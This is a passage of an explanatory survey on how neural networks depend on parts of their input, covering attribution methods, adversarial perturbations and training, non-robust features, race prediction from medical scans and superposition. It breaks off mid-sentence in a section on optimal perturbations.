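# Which parts of the input drive a neural network's training and predictions, and whether they mean anything to people

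## How a network's dependence on parts of its input is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the colour values of an image's pixels, passes them through layers of simple units, and outputs another list, such as a score for each label the image might have. Each unit adds up its inputs, counting some more heavily than others, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Some parts of the input have a large effect on the output and others have almost none, and the parts with a large effect are often not the ones a person would point to. Researchers have several ways of measuring this effect, which do not all measure the same thing and can disagree even about a function with two inputs.

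Text has to become numbers before a network can process it. A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. To predict the next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. An image classifier computes probabilities for its labels in the same way.

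Training needs examples with known answers and a number, the loss, that measures how wrong the network is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If the next word really is "all", the loss in the four-word example is about 0.8; if it is "that", the loss is about 2.5. Gradient descent then computes the slope of the average loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small step downhill:

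new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss)

where η is the step size. Training repeats this step a great many times.

The content of an input can matter in two ways: it can change a prediction while the weights are fixed, or it can change the weights during training. One effect can easily be large while the other is small. Suppose the network already labels a training image correctly with probability 0.999. That prediction may depend on a handful of pixels, so covering them would change it. But the loss on the image and its gradient with respect to the weights are close to zero, so the image barely changes the weights at the next step. By contrast, the network gives a mislabeled image's assigned label a low probability, so the gradient is large and the image changes the weights much more.

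### What changes a prediction

The measurement that takes the least computation is the input gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input value changes slightly. For a linear model, the gradient is the coefficient on each input, and multiplying each coefficient by its input value and adding the results gives the whole prediction apart from the constant term. A deep network is not linear, so the gradient describes its behaviour only near one input. A token cannot change slightly, so for text the gradient is calculated for the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network.

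Small changes to an input can barely affect a network's score even when the score depends on that input. In Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, an image classifier called Inception labels a photograph "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961, but multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value and adding up the results gives only 0.000046. The gradients also highlight pixels below a bridge that seem to have nothing to do with fireboats. When the image is scaled from black to full brightness, the score jumps early and levels off at about a fifth of full brightness, which is why small changes to the full-brightness photograph have almost no effect.

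Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found this early levelling-off in most of the images they ran through Inception. They suspect that the gradient on an important feature approaches zero only after the network has learned that feature well. If they are right, a pixel with a near-zero gradient may be either irrelevant or decisive.

An alternative is to remove part of the input and measure how the network's behaviour changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 existing methods as versions of this idea. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour they then examine (such as a single prediction or the loss over a whole dataset) and how they summarise the results as a score. "Feature" here means any measurable property of an input that a network can use, whether or not anyone has a word for it.

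A pixel has no "off" setting, so there are several ways to remove it. Researchers can paint it black, blur it, fill it with values from other images, or train a separate network without it, and the resulting scores may differ. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish replacement values chosen without regard to the remaining features from values that plausibly occur with them. The two give the same scores only when the features are statistically independent, which neighbouring pixels are not. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method, meaning a procedure that scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output, relies on assumptions. Whether the scores reflect what a network actually uses is a separate dispute.

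Researchers can also remove one kind of feature, such as colour, from every test image. The resulting drop in accuracy is the network's feature reliance on colour.

One can also reverse the procedure and look for a small part of the input that is enough by itself. *What made you do this?* (2018) introduced the sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels or words that keeps the network's confidence above a chosen threshold while everything else is masked. In an image, the algorithm masks pixels one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose loss lowers confidence least. Once every pixel is masked, it builds the subset by restoring pixels, starting with the last one masked, until confidence passes the threshold. It masks every pixel first because confidence can fall and then recover as more pixels are masked. On one handwritten 9, stopping when confidence first fell below a threshold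 of 0.7 would have left a larger subset than necessary.

Testing pixels one by one takes a number of evaluations that grows with the square of the pixel count, so for large images Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ranked pixels by gradient and masked them in batches. The slower search was practical on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. There they found subsets that averaged under 5% of the image and that the network still classified with at least 99% confidence. These subsets are specific to one trained network, though. Pixels picked using one network gave that network 94.8% accuracy, while a second network of the same design, trained separately, reached 25.8% on the same pixels.

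### Two inputs, several answers

A function small enough to check by hand shows how far these measurements can diverge. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, drew it as a tiny network. As a formula it is

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

so the output is the sum of the inputs, capped at 1. Set both inputs to 1. The sum is 2, well over the cap, and nudging either input changes nothing: both input gradients are zero. Now delete x₁ by setting it to 0. The sum is 1 and the output is still 1. Deleting x₂ instead gives the same result. Judged by gradients or by single removals, neither input matters. Delete both, however, and the output falls from 1 to 0.

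A search for a sufficient subset instead returns x₁ alone or x₂ alone, depending on which one the algorithm masks first. Integrated gradients, the remedy in the Unofficial Google Data Science post, can divide the credit between them. It averages the gradient for each input along a straight path from a blank baseline to the actual values, then multiplies each average by that input's change from the baseline. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the rest, so each input receives ½, and the two halves add up to the output's full change of 1. With (1, 0) as the baseline, both inputs receive 0 because the output is 1 along the whole path.

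These answers are all correct, because whether x₁ is important depends on how large a change is considered, what happens to the other inputs meanwhile, and what the comparison is. Ordinary inputs may well contain the same redundancy. A photograph of a dog has two ears, a muzzle and fur, and a network might need only one of them. If removing a single pixel or word leaves the output unchanged, that is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores it.

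### What changes the weights

Removal also gives the cleanest definition of a training example's influence, which is how much the network's predictions change when it is retrained without that example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats this measure as the gold standard but also as infeasible, since it needs a new training run for every example. The measure also has the same weakness as the single removals above. If a training set holds two copies of a passage, deleting either copy may change almost nothing. Averaging the effect over all possible subsets of the training data would address this, but it is even less feasible because it needs far more training runs.

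The affordable approximations use gradients with respect to the weights. Write g(z) for the gradient of the loss on example z. A small step of gradient descent on z lowers the loss on some other example z′ by roughly

η × g(z) · g(z′)

where the dot stands for multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up. If the gradients point the same way, training on one example helps with the other; if they point opposite ways, it hurts. Influence functions, which come from classical statistics, adjust this product using the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A method called TracIn leaves the Hessian out and adds up the plain products over saved checkpoints of the training run, weighting each by the step size.

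A large product between two examples' gradients does not show what the examples have in common. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) put questions from each of five benchmarks into seven answer formats, to vary task and format separately. When examples from different benchmarks had answers with the same kind of structure, such as a choice among four options, their gradients had a cosine near 0.4 after a correction for noise. The cosine was near zero for examples from the same benchmark with different kinds of answer. In this experiment, gradient similarity therefore reflected the format of the answers rather than shared knowledge or skill.

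Another method is to observe the network as it trains. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, recorded the loss on every training image and, at a given step, selected the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most. This change approximates the size of an example's gradient and takes less compute. The gradients they computed directly for several of these groups were consistently much larger than those for random images. They identified what the images in each group had in common by looking at them, which can only reveal features that people can recognise. Groups of text can be defined more strictly. In one of theirs, every sequence ends with a colon followed by either "the" or a new line.

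### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

The methods described above for analyzing a prediction mostly delete parts of the input or measure how sensitive the output is to each input value separately. An adversarial perturbation can change every pixel at once, in a combination chosen to alter the network's answer, while the picture looks the same to a person. The changes are small, but their effects add up across pixels. For example, if an output is a weighted sum of 3,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, then shifting each pixel by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by 3,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.9.

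A real network is not a weighted sum, so finding a good combination takes a search. The standard one is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their work. The attacker first fixes a set of allowed changes, typically that no pixel may move by more than some small ε. Then the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss, and pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to the limit. In symbols, one step is

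xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL) )

with Π for the pulling back, or projection. The attacker repeats the step until the loss stops rising. This is training turned around: the weights stay fixed, the input moves, and the loss goes up.

Such a search is not guaranteed to find the worst allowed change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and for each image the losses it reached were close together. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. This is good evidence about gradient-based search, but there may still be rare, much worse perturbations that gradients do not lead to.

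PGD can also miss inputs that the output depends on. Suppose the output is min(x₁ + x₂, 1) and both inputs are 1. An attacker who can shift each input by up to 0.5 can't bring the sum below 1, so the output stays the same even though it depends entirely on those two inputs.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of examples, one runs PGD to find damaging perturbations and then takes an ordinary gradient descent step on the perturbed images, with their correct labels. Formally, the aim is to find weights θ that solve

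min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an input, y its label and δ the perturbation. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The early results were partial: the best CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. Adversarial training is also useful as an instrument. It raises the loss for relying on any feature that a small perturbation can reverse, so the differences between an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one give some indication of what the ordinary one had been using.

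### Three tests of meaning

When one of these measurements picks out influential pixels or words, we can ask three separate questions about their meaning to people: whether a person can perceive the feature, whether they can name it, and whether they would accept it as a reason for the answer.

A ruler in a medical photograph passes the first two tests but fails the third. Carter and colleagues cite a cancer classifier that did well on its test data but turned out to base its decisions on rulers, which were in the picture when a dermatologist already suspected cancer. Anyone can see and name a ruler, but few people would accept it as grounds for a diagnosis. Rosenfeld and Risteski discuss a milder case, blue sky. In CIFAR-10, a bright blue background most often appears with planes, but it does not make the object in front of it a plane. Wheels pass all three tests as evidence that a picture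 shows a car or a truck.

People can see the scattered coloured dots in the sparse pixel subsets but cannot name what they show. Carter and colleagues describe the subsets as semantically meaningless, with no recognisable part of an object among them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports other patterns in standard image datasets that are highly predictive of the label but that people cannot perceive. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, and calls it useful if that number correlates with the right label. A feature could measure how furry an image is, or it could be a sum over pixels with no obvious meaning to a person. Ordinary training lowers the loss using whichever features predict well, whether or not they correspond to things people recognise, such as ears or a tail.

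Whether a cue passes the test of acceptance also depends on who is judging and for what purpose. The ruler is a valid predictor within its own dataset, but it reflects a suspicion the doctor already had, and it will stop working in a clinic that photographs every patient with a ruler, or no patient with one. People who call a network's cues "meaningless" may mean any of these failures, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

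### Five views of the influential content

Researchers can agree on all these measurements and still differ about what the influential content is. Five views are in play:

- Networks use real patterns that people cannot see, in particular non-robust features, which predict the label on ordinary data but which a small perturbation can reverse.
- Sensitivity comes from how networks store features: a network in superposition holds more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another.
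- Networks take the easiest useful cue, which is often a shortcut that predicts the label in the training data and fails when conditions change.
- A few unusual examples steer training through opposing signals, where two small groups of examples share a strong feature, such as a blue sky, but have labels that pull the network in opposite directions.
- Networks and people mostly use the same cues, and the strange cases are exceptions.

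## The view that networks use real patterns people cannot see

Researchers at first thought that networks were malfunctioning when adversarial perturbations changed their predictions. In the best-known example, reproduced in Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a network labelled a photograph "panda", then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too slight for anyone to see. One common explanation was overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its training images that do not recur in new ones. Another was that images have so many dimensions that almost any image may lie close to one that the network mislabels. On either explanation, the perturbation carries no information about gibbons.

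The view that networks use real patterns people cannot see starts with a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues. They argued that adversarial vulnerability is "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing ...". A feature generalises well if it predicts the label on new images and not only on the training images. On this account, photographs of gibbons contain faint patterns that photographs of pandas mostly lack. Networks learn these patterns during training although people cannot see them, and an attacker who adds them to a photograph of a panda changes the network's answer.

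### Useful, robust and non-robust features

To make the claim precise, Ilyas and colleagues take a problem with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale every feature f so that it averages 0 over the data and has a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of [ y × f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each input:

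average of [ min over allowed δ of y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if no γ ≥ 0 satisfies the second condition. The worst-case average is then negative, so an attacker can make the feature indicate the wrong label on average.

Many weak features of this kind can together predict a label well. For example, 100 independent, normally distributed features might each have a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.1 in the label's direction (+0.1 when y is +1, −0.1 when y is −1). The sign of any single feature matches the label only 54% of the time. The sum of all 100 has a mean of 10 in the label's direction and a variance of 100, so its standard deviation is 10. The sum has the wrong sign only when it falls more than one standard deviation below its mean, so a classifier that uses it is right about 84% of the time.

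Suppose an attacker shifts every feature by 0.2 against the label. Each mean becomes −0.1, the mean of the sum becomes −10, and accuracy drops to about 16%. Each feature has moved by only a fifth of its standard deviation. The shifted example is a distance of 2 from the original, while two ordinary examples with the same label are typically about 14 apart. All 100 features are useful, since ρ is about 0.1, but non-robust, since the worst-case average is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1.

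A single precise feature can have the same weakness. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions around opposite averages. In a small version of their model, measurement A averages 1 in the label's direction with a standard deviation of 1, while measurement B averages only 0.1 but with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 40. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time. Shifting B by 0.2 against the label cuts its accuracy to 9%, while the same shift in A leaves it at 98.4%. The size of the attack is measured the same way for both, but a shift of 0.2 is four standard deviations for B and only a fifth of one for A. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, the attacker does least harm when the data vary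 equally in every direction.

Ignoring B would protect the classifier, but using A alone gives only 84% accuracy, so ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on B. In this model, adversarial training has roughly the same effect as adding spread to B, which lowers the weight the classifier gives B.

The definitions include one uninteresting case, a mixture of a visible, robust feature and a useless one that is easy to perturb. The mixture is useful and non-robust, although everything it reveals about the label is visible. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that their experiments rule it out as an explanation of their results, because a network that had learned only from changes to the useless part would fail on new images.

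### Four rebuilt training sets

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and sort them by these formulas, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to do the sorting. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10 images and a standard image network called ResNet-50. They measured a perturbation's size ε as the straight-line distance between the old and new pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An ε of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than 0.01.

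The robust training set is meant to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Its construction has four steps:

1. Train a network adversarially.
2. Run a training image through it and record the activity of the last layer before the output, which holds the numbers from which the network computes its label scores.
3. Pick another training image at random and adjust its pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until it produces nearly the same activity.
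4. Store the adjusted image with the label of the image from step 2.

Because the starting image is random, whatever else it contains has no connection with the stored label, so a new network gains nothing by learning it. The non-robust training set comes from the same procedure with an ordinarily trained network in step 1. Its images tend to look like their random starting images, so most appear to have the wrong label.

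The other two sets use adversarial perturbations directly. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network and chose a target class for each training image. They then perturbed the image with 100 steps of PGD, this time lowering the loss for the target class, with ε set to 0.5, and labeled the result with the target class. In the random-label set, the target is a random class. In the fixed-label set, it is always the class after the image's original class in the list, so every dog image has the label "frog".

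They then trained new networks on each set and tested them on the original test images with the correct labels. All the networks in this table had ordinary training except the one in the second row.

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
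| Robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Fixed-label set | 43.7% | not reported | not reported |

Training on the robust set produced a fairly robust network, although its training included no attacks. Changing the data was enough, so ordinary training alone does not cause the vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues ran up to 2,500 attack steps against this network, and its accuracy at ε = 0.25 levelled off at about 48%. New networks with different architectures gave the same results, which suggests that the rebuilt images do not simply encode the weights of the network used to make them.

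The network trained on rebuilt images still had much lower accuracy under attack than one trained adversarially, 48% compared with 82%. Part of this gap arises because the rebuilt images differ from natural ones. On unseen images rebuilt by the same procedure, the network's accuracy under attack was 62%.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

The random-label and fixed-label results are the main evidence for this view. A person who studied the fixed-label set would learn to call dogs frogs, and would get every real test image wrong. A person who studied the random-label set would learn nothing and score about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. The networks scored 43.7% after training on the fixed-label set and 63.3% after training on the random-label set. On a simplified version of ImageNet, with larger photographs in nine groups of animals, the corresponding scores were 64.4% and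 87.9%.

A network trained on the fixed-label set had seen the label "frog" only on pictures of dogs with a faint added pattern, yet it often labelled unperturbed test images of frogs correctly. It could do so only if the added pattern, or something close to it, also occurs in ordinary photographs of frogs. If the perturbations had been noise, or quirks of the one network used to compute them, learning them would not have helped on natural images.

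The fixed-label set is the stricter test. In the random-label set, a perturbation towards "frog" might make the picture very slightly more frog-like in a way a person could in principle see, and Gabriel Goh found that this leak accounts for a small amount of accuracy. In the fixed-label set, a network that relied on visible content would fit every training label but get every test image wrong.

Ilyas and colleagues found that the fixed-label network followed what it would have learned from the visible content of its training images, such as labeling a real dog "frog", on 16.2% of test images. They then rebuilt the training set using perturbations computed from an adversarially trained network. These perturbations should contain far fewer useful invisible patterns. A network trained on this version followed the visible content on 65.5% of test images and gave the correct label on 5.8%, so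 the rebuilding procedure does not produce correct answers by itself. The original fixed-label and random-label networks also reached 44% and 55% accuracy, respectively, on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected by other researchers, so the patterns are not specific to the original test images.

These experiments show that the data contains patterns people cannot see, and that these patterns are enough to train a moderately accurate classifier. They do not measure how much of an ordinary network's 95% accuracy depends on such patterns when visible features are also reliable. They also do not cover every adversarial perturbation, since Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not exploit these patterns. Later tests have examined how far the 2019 claim extends.

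A perturbation computed on one network often fools another with a different architecture and different training images, so an attacker does not need access to the network under attack. The view also explains this transfer, which had puzzled researchers. If two networks have learned the same faint patterns from similar data, adding one of those patterns to an image should affect both. There would be little reason for perturbations to transfer if they exploited chance details of one network's weights.

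To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-label set computed from a ResNet-50. The architectures that were most accurate on ordinary test images after this training were also the ones that attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled most often. This was also true when they counted only attacks that produced the label the attacker wanted. Five architectures is a small sample, and a more capable architecture might learn more of any pattern. But Nakkiran designed perturbations not to transfer and found them useless for training a good classifier, which fits the same explanation.

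### Race in medical images

Networks can also use patterns people cannot see in images without adversarial perturbations, such as ordinary medical scans. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Radiologists know of no sign of race in such images, and they do no better than chance at the task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

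The usual score here is the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including some from datasets they had not trained on, and 0.81 on mammograms. A later network, in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, scored 0.95 on mammograms.

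Gichoya and colleagues first tested whether the networks were simply detecting body size, or diseases that are more common in one group. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the disease labels reached at most 0.61. A model given age, sex, disease and body size together reached 0.65. When they removed the brightest pixels to suppress information about bone density, the AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 in one dataset. After training on data in which every group had the same mix of diseases, the AUC was 0.75, which is harder to reconcile with their other results.

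They also tried to find where in the image the information was. One test used a high-pass filter, which keeps fine detail and removes broad areas of light and dark. Networks trained on the filtered images still did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. In most cases, one ninth of the image gave almost the same result as the whole. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (2021), reports an AUC of 0.85 to 0.87 with the lungs removed, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for complete images. The team could not isolate any feature that explained the networks' performance.

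The results of Gichoya and colleagues are strong evidence that medical images contain predictive patterns that experts do not see. These patterns are not necessarily non-robust features in the 2019 sense, because that definition depends only on whether an attacker can reverse a pattern with a small perturbation. A pattern that people cannot see may still be hard for an attacker to disturb. Gichoya and colleagues did not test such perturbations, and some of the information survived heavy damage to the images. The AUC was still 0.74 to 0.80 with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 with blurring.

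Later work has identified part of the signal. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each X-ray to the percentage of pixels at each level of grey, which removes all the anatomy. A set of decision trees predicted race from these percentages with an AUC of 0.77, while networks given full images in the same study reached 0.99. A good deal of the information therefore lies in the overall mix of greys, which people can't judge by eye but can plot on a chart. The rest must come from how the greys are arranged.

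Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, are more sceptical that networks detect anything specific to race. In their study of heart ultrasound videos, networks predicted sex and age well but race poorly, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.71 at a second hospital. As they shifted the training data from balanced groups towards a set in which all the white patients were men and all the others women, the AUC for race rose towards the network's AUC for sex. Across these experiments and similar ones with age, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. A network can therefore appear to recognise race when it recognises something else that differs between the groups.

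That mechanism is real, but the measured confounders do not account for the X-ray results. Gichoya and colleagues found no appreciable difference in performance between men and women or between age groups, and their combined model of age, sex, disease and body size performed far worse than the image networks. Unmeasured differences could still contribute. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites work that found technical settings, such as the position in which the X-ray was taken, to be major contributors. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, which would be consistent with the signal coming partly from patients' health. In August 2026, *AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues) still described the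 exact mechanisms as unclear.

A network that can learn to predict race does not necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease. Gichoya and colleagues thought that diagnostic networks appear to use it, because other studies had found that they perform differently for different racial groups. To test how much racial information a diagnostic network retains, Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect diseases, froze it, and trained only a new final stage to predict race from its internal features. The AUC was 0.64, far below what networks trained to predict race achieve. The images therefore contained plenty of information about race that people cannot see, but the diagnostic network had kept little of it. On data from another hospital, the AUC was 0.62, and cropping the X-rays to the lungs reduced it to 0.59 with almost no loss in diagnostic performance.

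### Faithful and readable explanations

Ilyas and colleagues conclude from their results that as long as networks rely on patterns people cannot perceive, explanations cannot be "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". A faithful explanation has to include all the features the network used, but a human-meaningful one can refer only to things people recognise. Some attribution methods produce cleaner pictures by building in assumptions about what an explanation should look like. On this view, those pictures hide features the network uses.

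They propose changing the network instead of the explanation, by building assumptions about human perception into training. Adversarial training is a crude way of doing this. Other researchers had noticed that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks look more like recognisable objects, and the model of two bell-shaped clouds suggests why. In the example with measurements A and B, the two classes differ mostly in A, but the ordinary classifier's gradient points almost entirely along B, about 83 degrees away from the line between the class averages. Adversarial training turns the gradient towards that line. It also lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3% to 90.8%.

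The conclusion follows if "readable" means that a person can recognise what is in the highlighted part of an image. It is weaker if other kinds of description count. For example, people cannot recognise the mix of greys in an X-ray by looking at the image, but a chart of it is both faithful and easy to read. Adversarial training is only a partial remedy because it targets fragile patterns, and the X-ray results suggest that some invisible patterns are not especially fragile.

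### Knowledge or artefact

Some patterns that people cannot see look like discoveries. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions networks that predict smoking and blood pressure from photographs of the retina, and others that predict patients' pain levels from knee X-rays. Buckner asks whether science should rely on patterns that nobody can see or understand.

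The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised an earlier version of this question with a puzzle. He defined "grue" as green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet everyone expects emeralds to be green after that date. Goodman concluded that people favour "green" only because it is entrenched in how they classify things. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped human perception to pick out properties that were useful to track. Buckner points out that this defends the properties people notice on practical grounds, and leaves open whether other properties would be as useful or more so. Properties people do not notice have the same kind of practical support if a network predicts accurately from them.

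Researchers had argued over whether non-robust features were signal or noise. Buckner adds a third possibility, the artefact, which is a product of the way a device or method processes its input. Lens flare, for example, reliably indicates where a bright light is, but there is no streak of light in the scene itself. Non-robust features could be similar by-products of how networks process images, so Buckner does not conclude that every predictive pattern is knowledge.

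A pattern is not an artefact just because people cannot see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. These contrasts are real and may matter a great deal to the bird's mate. Whether something counts as an artefact can also depend on the purpose. Lens flare, for example, is part of the picture when a film director adds it deliberately.

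Buckner suggests several ways to tell real patterns from by-products of the network. Researchers could work out which design choices in a network produce which features, as they did for the checkerboard patterns that once appeared in computer-generated images. They could also change a pattern and observe the effect. If changing a pattern in a protein chain changes how the protein folds, the pattern is more than a by-product of the network that found it. This test can't yet settle the status of the race signal in X-rays, because nobody has isolated a feature to change.

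Another method is to look for the same feature with many different techniques. The 2019 experiments partly do this, because several architectures learned from the same perturbations and the result carried over to a newly collected test set. But all of those architectures were neural networks with similar training, so they could share an artefact, just as cameras of different makes all produce lens flare.

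## The view that sensitivity comes from how networks store features

If some influential patterns are by-products of the network, like lens flare in a camera, something in the network must produce them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an early explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the source of the panda picture. They argued that networks are vulnerable to tiny changes in the input because they behave too much like weighted sums. In such a sum, the changes add up, as in the earlier example with 3,000 pixels. Even if the limit on how much each pixel can change stays the same, the effect on the output grows with the number of pixels.

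A clear example is a model with no hidden layers that used a weighted sum of pixels to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits. The shifts follow the signs of the model's weights, a pattern that a person would not readily connect with 3s or 7s.

Deep networks fit this account less well. The most common kind is made of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly where the boundaries between pieces fall along a straight line between two inputs. The line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many pieces, more than a line in a random direction did. So a network is not a single weighted sum between the original image and the attacked one. Small changes can still add up if neighbouring pieces have similar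 slopes, but the account does not explain why a deep network's output should depend, even slightly, on so many things unrelated to the answer.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition is one possible reason for this sensitivity. A layer with 20 units outputs 20 numbers, which define a point in a 20-dimensional space. Many researchers think that networks store each feature as a direction in this space, so the more of the feature an input has, the further the point moves in that direction. At most 20 directions can all be at right angles to one another, so a 21st feature has to overlap with some of the others. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define superposition as storing features in overlapping directions such that each feature can still be read back with tolerable error.

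*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. Each network was trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. With five features, two dimensions and feature values that were usually nonzero, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

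The cost is interference. Suppose that feature i has value aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction of length 1. The stored point is h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and the simplest way to read out feature j is to take the dot product of h with vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summing over every other feature i

The first term is the desired value. The sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with vⱼ.

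In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of about 0.31. If only feature 2 is active, with value 1, the readout for its neighbour, feature 1, is 0.31 when it should be 0. The network can remove this error by subtracting 0.31 from each readout and replacing negative results with 0. This also shrinks the true values, but larger weights can restore them. The correction fails if both neighbours of feature 1 are active, because the interference is then 0.62. This rarely happens with sparse features, so the network gains more from storing five features than it loses through occasional errors.

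An attacker can cause the rare case deliberately. Suppose a feature overlaps with 50 others by +0.1 or −0.1 each. Raising those with positive overlap by 0.1 and lowering those with negative overlap by 0.1 shifts the readout by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same adding-up, but here the small weights come from the overlaps between features. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, a network without superposition reconstructed its first feature from that feature alone, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …), while with superposition the weights were more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is small.

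The inputs in their basic experiments are independent, so feature 2 carries no information about feature 1. The extra entries are therefore only by-products of how the network stores features, unlike the 100 weak features of the previous section, each of which helps to predict the label. More data would not remove the extra entries, because superposition is the best solution for a small network even with unlimited sparse data. When Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations up to a tenth of the average input's length, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features stored per dimension.

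Storing features this way is useful in real networks because they compute many outputs from far fewer numbers. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers.

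### The best perturbation

Stevinson and colleagues worked out which perturbation does the most damage. Their network has an encoder, a matrix E that turns the input x into a stored point h = Ex, and a vector w for each class, whose dot product with h is that class's score. An attacker wants to raise the target class t above the source class s. A perturbation δ moves the stored point by Eδ, so it changes the margin between the two scores by

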